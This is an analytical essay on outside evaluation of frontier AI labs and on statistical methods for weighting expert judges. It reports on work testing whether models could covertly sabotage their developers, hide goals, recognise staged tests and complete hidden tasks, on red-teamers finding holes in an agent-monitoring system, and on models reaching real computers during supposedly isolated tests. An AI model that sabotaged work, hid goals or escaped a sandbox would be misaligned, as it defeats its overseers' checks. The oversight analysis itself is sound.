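Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities there. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in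 OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may expect another such offer.

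Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

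Apollo's right to disclose refusals matters a good deal. Suppose OpenAI would confirm 90% of harmless statements and 50% of damaging ones. A refusal is then five times as probable for a damaging statement, so readers who know about a refusal can treat it as evidence that the statement was damaging. If Apollo had to keep quiet about refusals, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked a finding or Apollo had found nothing.

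| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |
| What is off limits? | For METR: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages; free conversation with staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
| Who can block publication? | Anthropic, in the lowest tier; in the upper two it can only require redactions, which evaluators may dispute | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo needs confirmation of what staff tell it |

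The Geek's Russian-language report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property. These grounds are broad enough that much will depend on how OpenAI uses them.

### Objections and replies

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessments are very narrow. Von Arx adds that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval.

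OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested.

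Both sides have a point about scope. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for someone to refute, unlike "OpenAI is safe", and full access to the wrong documents would not help anyone test them. But a narrow assessment covers only the dangers someone thought of when drawing up the contract. Von Arx says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and a company that approves those conversations one by one could unintentionally prevent this.

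External evaluators also need employees to be willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dismissals could limit evaluators' access either way. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

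Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises a different objection to Anthropic's arrangement, that it is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

Whether six people are enough depends on how common the problems are and who chooses what to examine. If 5% of a company's internal tests have a serious fault, an evaluator who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one test in 10,000 has a fault, the chance is under 1%. Both figures assume that the evaluator picks the sample, and if the company picks it, 60 clean tests could be very weak evidence. Skilled attackers can also do much better than random checks. According to METR's log, one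 of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The companies still choose their evaluators, and this objection is harder to answer. Even if every candidate is honest, some will be more lenient than others, and a company can learn which from their earlier work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can itself request an outside review of the company's risk reports but, according to thezvi, had not done so for the August report.

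### What reviewers can check and what they take on trust

Access to a company's documents does not give a reviewer firsthand knowledge of what they describe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) shows this clearly because METR recorded the basis for its opinions. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that lead to catastrophe. METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

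METR accepted the main conclusion of Anthropic's report, that the risk was very low but not negligible. It agreed that five of the report's eight routes to catastrophe contributed little risk, and mostly agreed about the other three. But it disputed the strength of the evidence. It said that Opus 4.6 may have recognised that Anthropic's staged tests were artificial, and that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of what the model could do unaided. It also criticised the staff survey. METR was uncertain about one of the report's four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

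METR also changed its mind on some points because of information that Anthropic gave it privately. An automated scan of the model's training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. METR downgraded its objection about this after Anthropic said that its staff had looked over those environments and that they did not seem more worrying than the rest. METR dropped another objection entirely after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. These decisions may well have been right, but METR had to trust that Anthropic's explanations were accurate, and readers of the review have to trust METR's judgement of them.

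Private information can also make a reviewer more suspicious. One of Anthropic's experiments tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

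Two reviews of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see. SecureBio published a pilot review of the company's previous risk report, using material Anthropic had not made public. In September 2026, a group of outsiders reviewed a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, using only public documents. They considered Anthropic's claim that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon.

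The outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably could not do this. They could check whether the published evidence supported the claim, and they found weak points. Most of the case rested on the opinions of specialists, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In a test of designing RNA sequences, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do.

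The outside reviewers could not find out whether a larger budget would have raised the score, or see the specialists' assessments that Anthropic had not published. They also could not rely on another outsider's checks. Anthropic had given third parties an early version of the model to assess other dangers, such as autonomous action, but had disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

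A reviewer with access like SecureBio's can answer some of these questions by comparing unpublished results with the company's summary and asking about gaps, but can't confirm from documents that the safeguards are running. The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap in the coverage of Anthropic's biological classifiers. Finding that gap required checking live traffic, because an accurate description of the classifiers would not have revealed it.

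SecureBio also has a tie that the September reviewers did not have to declare. *SecureBio*, an online summary of the group's part in testing Claude Mythos Preview, lists several automated tests that the group helped develop, including one on virology and one on evading the screening of DNA orders. The group knows these tests better than almost anyone, but it might be slow to notice their faults. The two reviews covered different evidence and different models, so they are not two judgments on the same question.

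### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

An evaluator can be free of a company's influence and still make the same mistakes as other evaluators. The *effective number of judges*, which Clemen and Winkler derived in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), measures how much these shared mistakes matter.

Suppose $n$ judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

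$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}{n}.$$

The first term in the brackets comes from each judge's own variance, and the second from the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different judges. If the judges were independent, an average of $k$ of them would have variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five judges with $\rho = 0.5$ are worth $5/3$, or about 1.7, independent judges. As $n$ grows, $k$ approaches $1/\rho$, so with $\rho = 0.5$ no number of judges can be worth more than two independent ones. The limit makes sense if each judge's error is part shared and part personal. If half of the variance comes from a mistake common to all the judges, averaging can remove only the personal half.

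The final column below shows how this affects a unanimous panel. The calculation starts from even odds and assumes that five judges each give evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of 3. It multiplies their average log-odds shift by the effective number of judges instead of by five. This is exact if the judges' errors follow a bell curve and approximate otherwise.

| Correlation of errors | Five judges are worth | Limit for any number | Odds of safety |
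|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | None | 243 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 21 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 4 to 1 |

The formula also works fairly well for yes-or-no verdicts. In the earlier example of shared mistakes, judges B and C are each right 80% of the time and are both wrong on 10% of systems. Their errors have a correlation of 0.375, so the formula counts them as 1.45 independent judges and gives their agreement a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. The exact ratio is $0.7/0.1 = 7$. Treating them as independent would give 16.

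The correlation $\rho$ in the formula is between the judges' errors, and is easy to confuse with how often they agree. Two excellent judges will agree nearly all the time because both are right. An organiser therefore can't infer $\rho$ from matching reports, and has to estimate it from questions with known answers or from what the judges have in common. Few evaluators have enough questions with known answers to use the first method. It is more realistic to try several values of $\rho$ and see whether the decision changes.

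Adding a different kind of judge helps more than adding many similar ones. If the five judges with $\rho = 0.5$ recruit ten more like themselves, the panel goes from being equivalent to 1.7 independent judges to 1.9. Adding one equally accurate judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise that number to 2.7, if the organiser gives that judge proper weight.

### Where shared errors come from

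The most obvious way for developers and evaluators to make the same error is to rely on the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists SecureBio's virology test among the three benchmarks that AI companies most commonly use to assess biological risk. If high scores on it exaggerate how much a model helps real attackers, both groups will overestimate the danger. The 2025 laboratory trial is a reason to take this seriously, since models that did very well on troubleshooting questions gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work.

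Evaluators can also use the same tests. Several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached real computers during supposedly isolated hacking tests. Irregular, which had supplied the tests, later said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one problem in one scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anyone who treated each disclosure as separate evidence of a company's carelessness would have counted the same mistake several times.

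If an experiment inside Anthropic has an undetected fault, the fault affects the findings of every reviewer who relies on its results, even if the reviewers are independent of each other. METR learned about the flawed experiment on hidden tasks only because Anthropic mentioned it. Evaluators who run their own tests avoid this problem, but they still depend on the company to supply the right version of the model.

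Similar training and professional contacts produce subtler overlaps. Staff from METR and SecureBio helped write *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. A common standard makes reports easier to compare and check, but if it omits something important, evaluators who follow it will probably omit the same thing.

Funding can have a similar effect even when no one asks for a particular answer. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors support people whose view of the dangers seems sensible to them, so evaluators with the same donors are likely to worry about the same risks and neglect the same ones. Taking money from AI companies instead would reduce this overlap but create a more direct conflict of interest.

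METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare the two companies by the same standards, which no insider could do. But if METR's methods miss a type of deception, they will miss it at both companies, and two reassuring reports would provide little more evidence than one.

### Audit laws and auditor registers

An audit law like Illinois's, or a public register of auditors like California's, can address some of these conditions better than others. A legislature can forbid auditors to hold shares in the companies they audit, require those companies to open their records, and protect auditors' right to publish. Officials can check whether such rules have been obeyed without knowing much about AI. Expertise is harder to ensure, because being registered or hired as an auditor doesn't show how many flaws the auditor would miss. The industry's voluntary standards have a similar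 emphasis. AEF-1, to which METR (2025) says its staff contributed, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

Regulators could measure auditors' expertise with a version of seed questions. They could plant ten known faults in a test system, or use an old version of a company's safeguards whose weaknesses other evaluators found and the company has since repaired. The regulator would give each applicant the same time and access, then count the faults the applicant found and the false alarms it raised. Ten faults, like ten seed questions, would give only a rough measure, and if many mediocre auditors applied, some would pass by luck. The regulator would also have to keep the faults secret and add new ones as models changed, because an auditor who is good at finding old weaknesses may not recognise new ones.

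## Weights when competence is unknown or changing

Even a well-run register would begin with auditors who have found few planted faults or none, and officials would still have to decide how far to believe their first reports. An organiser may have no record for a judge, a record of only ten answers, or a longer record from models that nobody uses any more. (Numbers in this section without a named source are invented.)

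### A judge with no record

Suppose a new evaluator is equally likely to be excellent, with a competence of 0.95, or barely better than a coin toss, with a competence of 0.55. If it calls a model safe, the chance that it is right is the average, 0.75, so even odds that the model is safe become 3 to 1. An evaluator with a known competence of 0.75 would deserve the same weight, because the weight of a single verdict depends only on average competence.

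The organiser has to average the competences before applying the log-odds rule. The verdict has a likelihood ratio of 19 if the evaluator is excellent and 1.2 if it is weak. Averaging those two ratios gives about 10, which is more than three times too high.

The average is no longer enough when the same evaluator gives a second verdict. Suppose it runs a fresh set of tests on the same model and again says "safe". If its competence were known to be 0.75, and its errors on the two sets of tests were independent, the odds would be $3 \times 3 = 9$ to 1. But both verdicts depend on the same unknown skill, so the correct odds are

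$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.95^2 + 0.55^2\right)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.05^2 + 0.45^2\right)} = \frac{0.6025}{0.1025} \approx 5.9.$$

An excellent evaluator is almost never wrong twice, but a weak one is wrong twice 20% of the time, and repeating the tests does little to rule out a weak evaluator's error. A third "safe" raises the odds to 11 to 1, instead of the 27 to 1 that independent verdicts would give. For two verdicts, the formula for the effective number of judges gives nearly the same odds. Because the evaluator's skill is unknown, its errors have a correlation of 0.21, so two verdicts count as 1.65 independent ones and give odds of 6.1 to 1. Two different evaluators with unrelated skills would give 9 to 1.

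The verdicts also provide some evidence about the evaluator. If the two verdicts agree, the chance that the evaluator is excellent rises from 50% to 64%. If they contradict each other, they cancel out, and that chance falls to 16%.

These results depend on the evaluator being at least slightly better than chance. If its competence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 and its verdict has no weight. An organiser who gives an unknown evaluator some weight therefore needs a reason to expect some skill, such as a sensible test method or adequate access.

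### A judge with a short record

A judge who has answered eight out of ten seed questions correctly has an estimated competence of 0.8, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.94. Across that interval, the judge's verdict ranges from worthless to strong enough to multiply the odds by about 16.

*Shrinkage* means moving an estimate towards what the organiser expected before seeing the record. If the judge got $r$ answers right out of $n$, the shrunk estimate is

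$$\hat{p} = \frac{r + n_0 p_0}{n + n_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the competence the organiser expected and $n_0$ is the number of answers that this expectation is worth. With an expectation of 0.5 worth ten answers, eight out of ten becomes $(8+5)/20 = 0.65$, and the likelihood ratio of the judge's next verdict drops from 4 to 1.9. A longer record shrinks less. With the same expectation, 80 right out of 100 becomes 0.77.

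An expectation of 0.5 is low for people the organiser invited because they know the subject. The panel's own average may be a better choice, and the spread of its scores shows how far to shrink each judge's score towards that average. Suppose a panel averages 70% on ten questions. Luck alone would give the judges' scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is no larger, the organiser has no evidence that the judges differ in skill and should treat them all as 70% judges. If it is 20 points, about half of the variance comes from real differences, and a judge who scored 90% should count as about an 80% judge.

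### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Shrinking the estimate of every judge's competence all the way to the panel's average produces equal weights, which have a good record. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed research from several fields and found that simple ways of combining forecasts often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy should in theory do better.

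Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the errors that people make when they estimate weights from a short record. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, put the explanation into algebra. Suppose two judges give estimates $y_1$ and $y_2$, each correct on average, and the organiser puts weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. If luck in the past record makes the estimated $w$ vary, independently of the new estimates, the variance of the combined error is

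$$V(\bar{w}) + \operatorname{var}(w)\,\operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2),$$

where $V(\bar{w})$ is the variance with the weight fixed at its average value. The second term is the price of estimating the weight. It is small when the judges nearly agree, because a wrong weight then makes little difference.

Equal weighting avoids the variance added by estimating the weight, but one half may be far from the best weight, $w^*$. This difference adds $(w^* - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 \operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$ to the lowest possible variance. If the estimated weight is right on average, it beats equal weighting only when its standard deviation is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

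The table applies this to two judges with independent errors, when the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. The last three columns give the variance of the combined error, so lower is better.

| Error variance of each judge | Best weight on the first | Best weights | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
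| 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the first judge is better, but an organiser who tries to weight the judges by skill gets a worse forecast than one who ignores the difference. In the third row, the gap in skill is large enough to make up for the errors in estimating the weights.

Claeskens and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. Two forecasters predicted the next number in a series, one from the latest value and the other from the value before that, and the weights came from thirty observations. When the two were about equally accurate, estimating the theoretically best weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% larger than equal weights did. When their accuracy differed, the estimated weights could reduce it by up to about 15%. Claeskens and colleagues say the estimated weights generally did better in those cases, but their results are more mixed, since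 the full formula did worse than equal weights in seven of the 13 settings.

A simpler formula, which ignores the correlation between the forecasters' errors, did better than equal weights in ten of the 13. Smith and Wallis also recommend leaving correlations out when estimating weights, because a short record measures them poorly. Shared errors still matter on a safety panel, so the organiser should try several plausible correlations.

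Learned weights can outperform equal weights when there is far more data than any safety panel has. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to forecast 100,000 time series. An equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, but the top three methods overall each learned from the whole collection at once. The second-place method used 42 features of each series to decide how to weight nine standard forecasts.

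The evidence for equal weights is also weaker than it looks. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the usual statistical tests can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because the variability of the underlying forecasts obscures the effect of the weights. A study that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real one. Smith and Wallis also found that, in one well-known example, the advantage of equal weights was too small to matter in practice.

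For a panel with little or no record, equal weights still seem the most sensible starting point. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that equal performance is a plausible default assumption when nobody knows who is better. It also shows that the best weights for equally good judges are not necessarily equal, because they are the weights that maximise the pool's expected disagreement. A judge whose errors differ from everyone else's should therefore get more than an equal share.

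Unequal weights are justified only when the gap in skill is both large and stable. Zheng and Zhang's panels of language models had such a gap when some members did very badly in every subject. The gap between specialists and superforecasters was not stable, because specialists forecast the AI benchmarks more accurately but superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial.

### Letting old results fade

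Because judges' skills and the models they judge both change, an organiser can discount old answers. The organiser keeps two running totals for each judge, right answers and all answers, and multiplies both by 0.8 whenever a new generation of models arrives. Ten answers from three generations ago then count as $10 \times 0.8^3$, or about 5.1.

Discounting a judge's record changes the estimate only by giving more weight to the organiser's prior expectation. The percentage stays the same, since nine right out of ten becomes 4.6 out of 5.1, still 90%. If the prior expectation is 0.5 and counts as much as ten answers, the estimate for this judge starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.64 after three generations without new results.

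The disadvantage is that the discounted record stays short. A judge who answers ten questions in every generation will never have a discounted count above 50. Wang and colleagues report that discounting, and the similar method of using only the most recent results, make the estimated weights more variable and work quite poorly if nothing has changed.

Suppose a judge's competence has just dropped from 0.8 to 0.6, and the judge has given ten answers since. An organiser who estimates competence from only those ten will have a root-mean-square error of about 0.155. One who uses the last forty will have an error of about 0.164, because thirty of the answers predate the drop, so discarding the older answers has hardly helped yet. If the judge had stayed at 0.8, the errors would have been 0.126 with ten answers and 0.063 with forty, so using only the latest ten would have doubled the error.

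Qian, Rolling and colleagues tested this trade-off in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), using simulated series of 150 numbers whose pattern changed abruptly after the 50th and 100th. They combined six forecasts in several ways. The table gives each method's average squared error relative to equal weighting, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Results used to set the weights | Weights from each forecaster's past errors | Weights aimed at matching the best forecaster | Weights from regression |
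|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.005 | 1.047 | 1.026 |
| Last 40 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 1.060 |
| Last 20 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 1.64 |

When the three methods used the full history, equal weights beat them all. Using only recent results improved the first two methods but made the third, regression, far worse, because regression estimates the best combination of all six forecasts and twenty results are too few for that. An organiser who only wants to know which judge has done best lately can therefore discard more of the history than one who wants six exact weights.

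### Fixed share

Discounting assumes that records go out of date gradually, whereas a new type of model can make last year's best judge one of the worst overnight. Herbster and Warmuth designed the *fixed-share* algorithm for sudden changes and published it in *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998). For judges who give probabilities, the steps are:

1. Give every judge the same share of the weight, and combine their probabilities in a linear pool.
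2. When the answer arrives, multiply each judge's share by the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened. Rescale the shares so that they add up to one.
3. Take a small fraction $\alpha$ of each judge's share and divide it equally among the other judges. Then return to the second step for the next question.

The third step, sharing, keeps every judge's weight high enough to recover quickly. Suppose judge A's weight is a million times judge B's. A new kind of model arrives, and from then on B assigns a probability of 80% to each outcome that occurs, while A assigns it 20%. Each answer shifts the ratio of their weights by a factor of four in B's favor, so without the sharing step B needs ten answers to catch up. With $\alpha = 0.05$, B's share of the weight never falls below 5%, and B overtakes A after two answers.

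Herbster and Warmuth prove a guarantee about the total loss, where the loss on each question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Imagine somebody with perfect hindsight who follows one of $n$ judges at a time and switches $k$ times over $T$ questions. The fixed-share pool's total loss will exceed that person's by at most

$$\ln n + k\ln(n-1) + k\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

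The first term comes from not knowing whom to follow at the start, the second from not knowing whom to follow after each switch, and the other two from not knowing when the switches will come. The formula has these terms because the algorithm is equivalent to spreading an initial belief over every possible sequence of leading judges, and the extra loss can't exceed the negative logarithm of the belief placed on the best sequence.

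The guarantee doesn't require judges to make independent errors or the future to resemble the past, but it is weak when the record is short. With five judges, forty questions, two switches and $\alpha = 0.05$, the extra loss is at most 12.3, or 0.31 per question. The geometric average of the pool's probabilities for what happened could be only 74% of that for the person with hindsight. With a thousand questions and $\alpha = 0.002$, that percentage is at least 98%.

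Choosing $\alpha$ involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of memory. If $\alpha$ is large, the pool responds quickly to a change but keeps taking weight away from a judge who is still the best. With $\alpha = 0.3$, no judge can start a question with more than 70% of the weight. The guarantee only compares the pool with the judges in it, so it offers no protection if every judge is wrong about the new model.

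### Judges who answer only some questions

A virologist has no reason to forecast hacking results, and an evaluator may have had access to only half the models. Comparing such judges by their percentage of correct answers is unfair, because one may have answered harder questions than another.

Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize*, solve this by comparing any two judges only on questions both answered. For each question, the organiser averages the probabilities from the judges who answer, using their current weights scaled up to total one. When the outcome is known, the organiser redistributes those judges' combined weight among them according to how well they did. Judges who abstained keep the same weight.

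Suppose a virologist, an evaluator and a computer security specialist each have a third of the weight. On a biology question, the virologist gives the outcome that later occurs a probability of 90%, the evaluator gives it 30%, and the security specialist abstains. Their pooled probability is 60%. Multiplying the virologist's weight by $0.9/0.6$ raises it to one half, and multiplying the evaluator's by $0.3/0.6$ lowers it to one sixth. The security specialist still has a third.

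The guarantee is that, on the questions any given judge answered, the pool's total loss exceeds that judge's by at most $\ln n$, which is 1.1 for three judges. A judge gains nothing by answering only easy questions, because the others who answer them will do well too.

If each judge has one share, a virologist's success in biology would still raise their weight on any hacking question they answered. An organiser can prevent this by giving each judge a separate entry for each kind of question, such as "SecureBio on pathogens" and "SecureBio on safeguards". But every extra entry increases $n$ and splits the same small set of answers among more entries.

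All of these methods learn only from the answers judges submit. If a judge abstains because a result is embarrassing, the organiser sees only a missing answer, and the judge's weight stays the same.

### What a record is worth on a new kind of system

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, and Klein studied people such as fire commanders whose quick judgements are often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the expert reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

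Someone who attacks AI safeguards for a living comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. A tester can make hundreds of attempts in a week and see whether each one gets a dangerous answer. But the cues the tester has learned may stop working when a company changes how it trains its models. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe meets neither condition, because no catastrophe has happened to learn from.

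People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An AI company that restricts a model it considers dangerous has the reverse problem. If no harm follows, nobody can tell whether the restriction worked or the warning was mistaken, and staff could become more or less cautious for no good reason.

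A judge's skill may not carry over to a new kind of system. One way to allow for this is to estimate the probability $s$ that it will, and to assume that otherwise the judge does no better than chance. If the judge's competence on familiar systems is $p$, competence on the new one is then $sp + (1-s)/2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, competence falls to 0.7, and the likelihood ratio of a verdict falls from 9 to about 2.3.

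The effect on a whole panel can be much larger, because judges who learned from the same older models may all lose their skill together. If three such judges all say "safe", their independent verdicts on a familiar system would give odds of $9^3 = 729$ to 1. On the new system, with an even chance that the skill of all three carries over and an even chance that none of it does, the odds are

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.5^3}{0.5 \times 0.1^3 + 0.5 \times 0.5^3} \approx 6.8.$$

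Nobody has a good way to measure $s$. Hemming and colleagues leave open how much seed questions can differ from the target before good results on the seed questions stop predicting good results on the target.

### When the yardstick goes out of date

A judge's record can stop being useful because the measure behind it stops working, even if the judge hasn't got any worse. METR summarises what AI models can do by a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June 2026 it gave three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

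Estimates can easily diverge once a model outgrows a test. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people eight hours and a model completes 90% of them, giving it odds of 9 to 1. To estimate its time horizon, the task length at which its odds of success are even, the evaluator has to guess how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. If they fall in proportion to length, the horizon is 72 hours. If they fall with the square of length, it is 24 hours. Only longer tasks could show which figure is right. Without them, an organiser who had asked three judges to predict the model's horizon would have no agreed answer to score them against.

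AISI's trend for hacking ability went out of date for a different reason. The measurements still worked, but projecting them forward gave the wrong answer. The institute had estimated how quickly models were improving at hacking tasks and then had to revise the estimate. By the time of *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), models were above the trend. Forecasters who extended the old trend would all have made the same mistake.

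Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that questions from many widely used ones have leaked into training data. A judge may therefore have decades of experience in virology or security but no more than two years of useful results on any one AI benchmark. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and private sets that developers can't train on. These would also give organisers a steady supply of seed questions.

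Experts' opinions change quickly too. In two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. An organiser who weights experts by forecasts from before such a change may be scoring views they no longer hold.

### Who chose the panel?

Equal weighting avoids relying on track records, which can mislead in many ways, but it isn't neutral because it lets whoever chooses the panel decide how much weight each view gets. Suppose five evaluators each put the chance of a serious flaw in a model at 30%. If the developer adds five consultants who each say 2%, the average falls to 16%, although nobody has changed their mind or found new evidence.

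Qian and colleagues raise the same problem about forecasting research. They added a useless forecast to a pool of two good ones, and separately added an exact copy of one of the two. In both cases the simple average got worse, while weights aimed at matching the best forecaster hardly changed. A copy makes the average worse because it counts one opinion twice. If two judges make independent errors of equal size, adding a copy of one raises the variance of the average error by 11%.

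They also suspect that equal weights have a good reputation partly because experts removed bad forecasts before the averaging. In another simulation, they ranked 20 forecasting models and combined only the best. When they kept the top 10%, learned weights beat equal weights by less than 1%. When they kept the top 80%, the advantage was 2.6% to 5.5%. People may also be less likely to publish cases where the simple average does badly.

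Performance weights also depend on somebody's choices, as a defender of equal weights can point out. A developer who writes the seed questions can favour judges who expect little to go wrong, for instance by choosing past tests in which little went wrong. But outsiders can read the seed questions and object to them more easily than they can object to the absence of an evaluator who was never invited.

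Another reply is to keep equal weights but count judges who share an employer and a method as one. If the five consultants work for the same firm and use the same method, the organiser can treat them as one judge, which raises the average in the example from 16% to 25%. Taking the median instead of the average would not solve the problem. The median resists one extreme opinion, but a sixth consultant would bring it down to 2%.

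The organiser can also screen the panel by a published rule and then give equal weight to everyone who remains. Wang and colleagues describe a version that first removes forecasters who do worse than a simple benchmark, then excludes pairs whose errors are too similar. Screening needs much less data than estimating exact weights, because the organiser only has to identify the worst forecasters and the near-duplicates.

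Qian and colleagues propose treating the simple average as one more forecaster, alongside a combination meant to match the best individual and one based on regression, and then weighting the three by their results. Under certain conditions, the method's average error exceeds that of the best of the three, or of the best individual forecaster, by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of settled questions grows. A panel with three settled questions would get almost no benefit from the method.

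Until a panel has a longer record, who is on it matters more than the formula for weighting its members. The developer in the example could not have moved the average from 30% to 16% if someone else had chosen the panel before the developer knew what each candidate was likely to say.

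## Combining the answers into a decision about a system

However somebody chooses a panel, its members will answer many separate questions, and whoever is in charge needs one decision, such as whether to release a model. (Numbers in this section without a named source are invented.)

### The IDEA protocol

Several recent panels on AI risk have used versions of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a variant called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Their risk models, published in December 2025, estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one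 makes, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The panel estimates these for AI systems of increasing ability, in four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the whole risk model, with background data on past attacks, and privately estimates every quantity, giving written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers show the group the median of the first estimates and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements.
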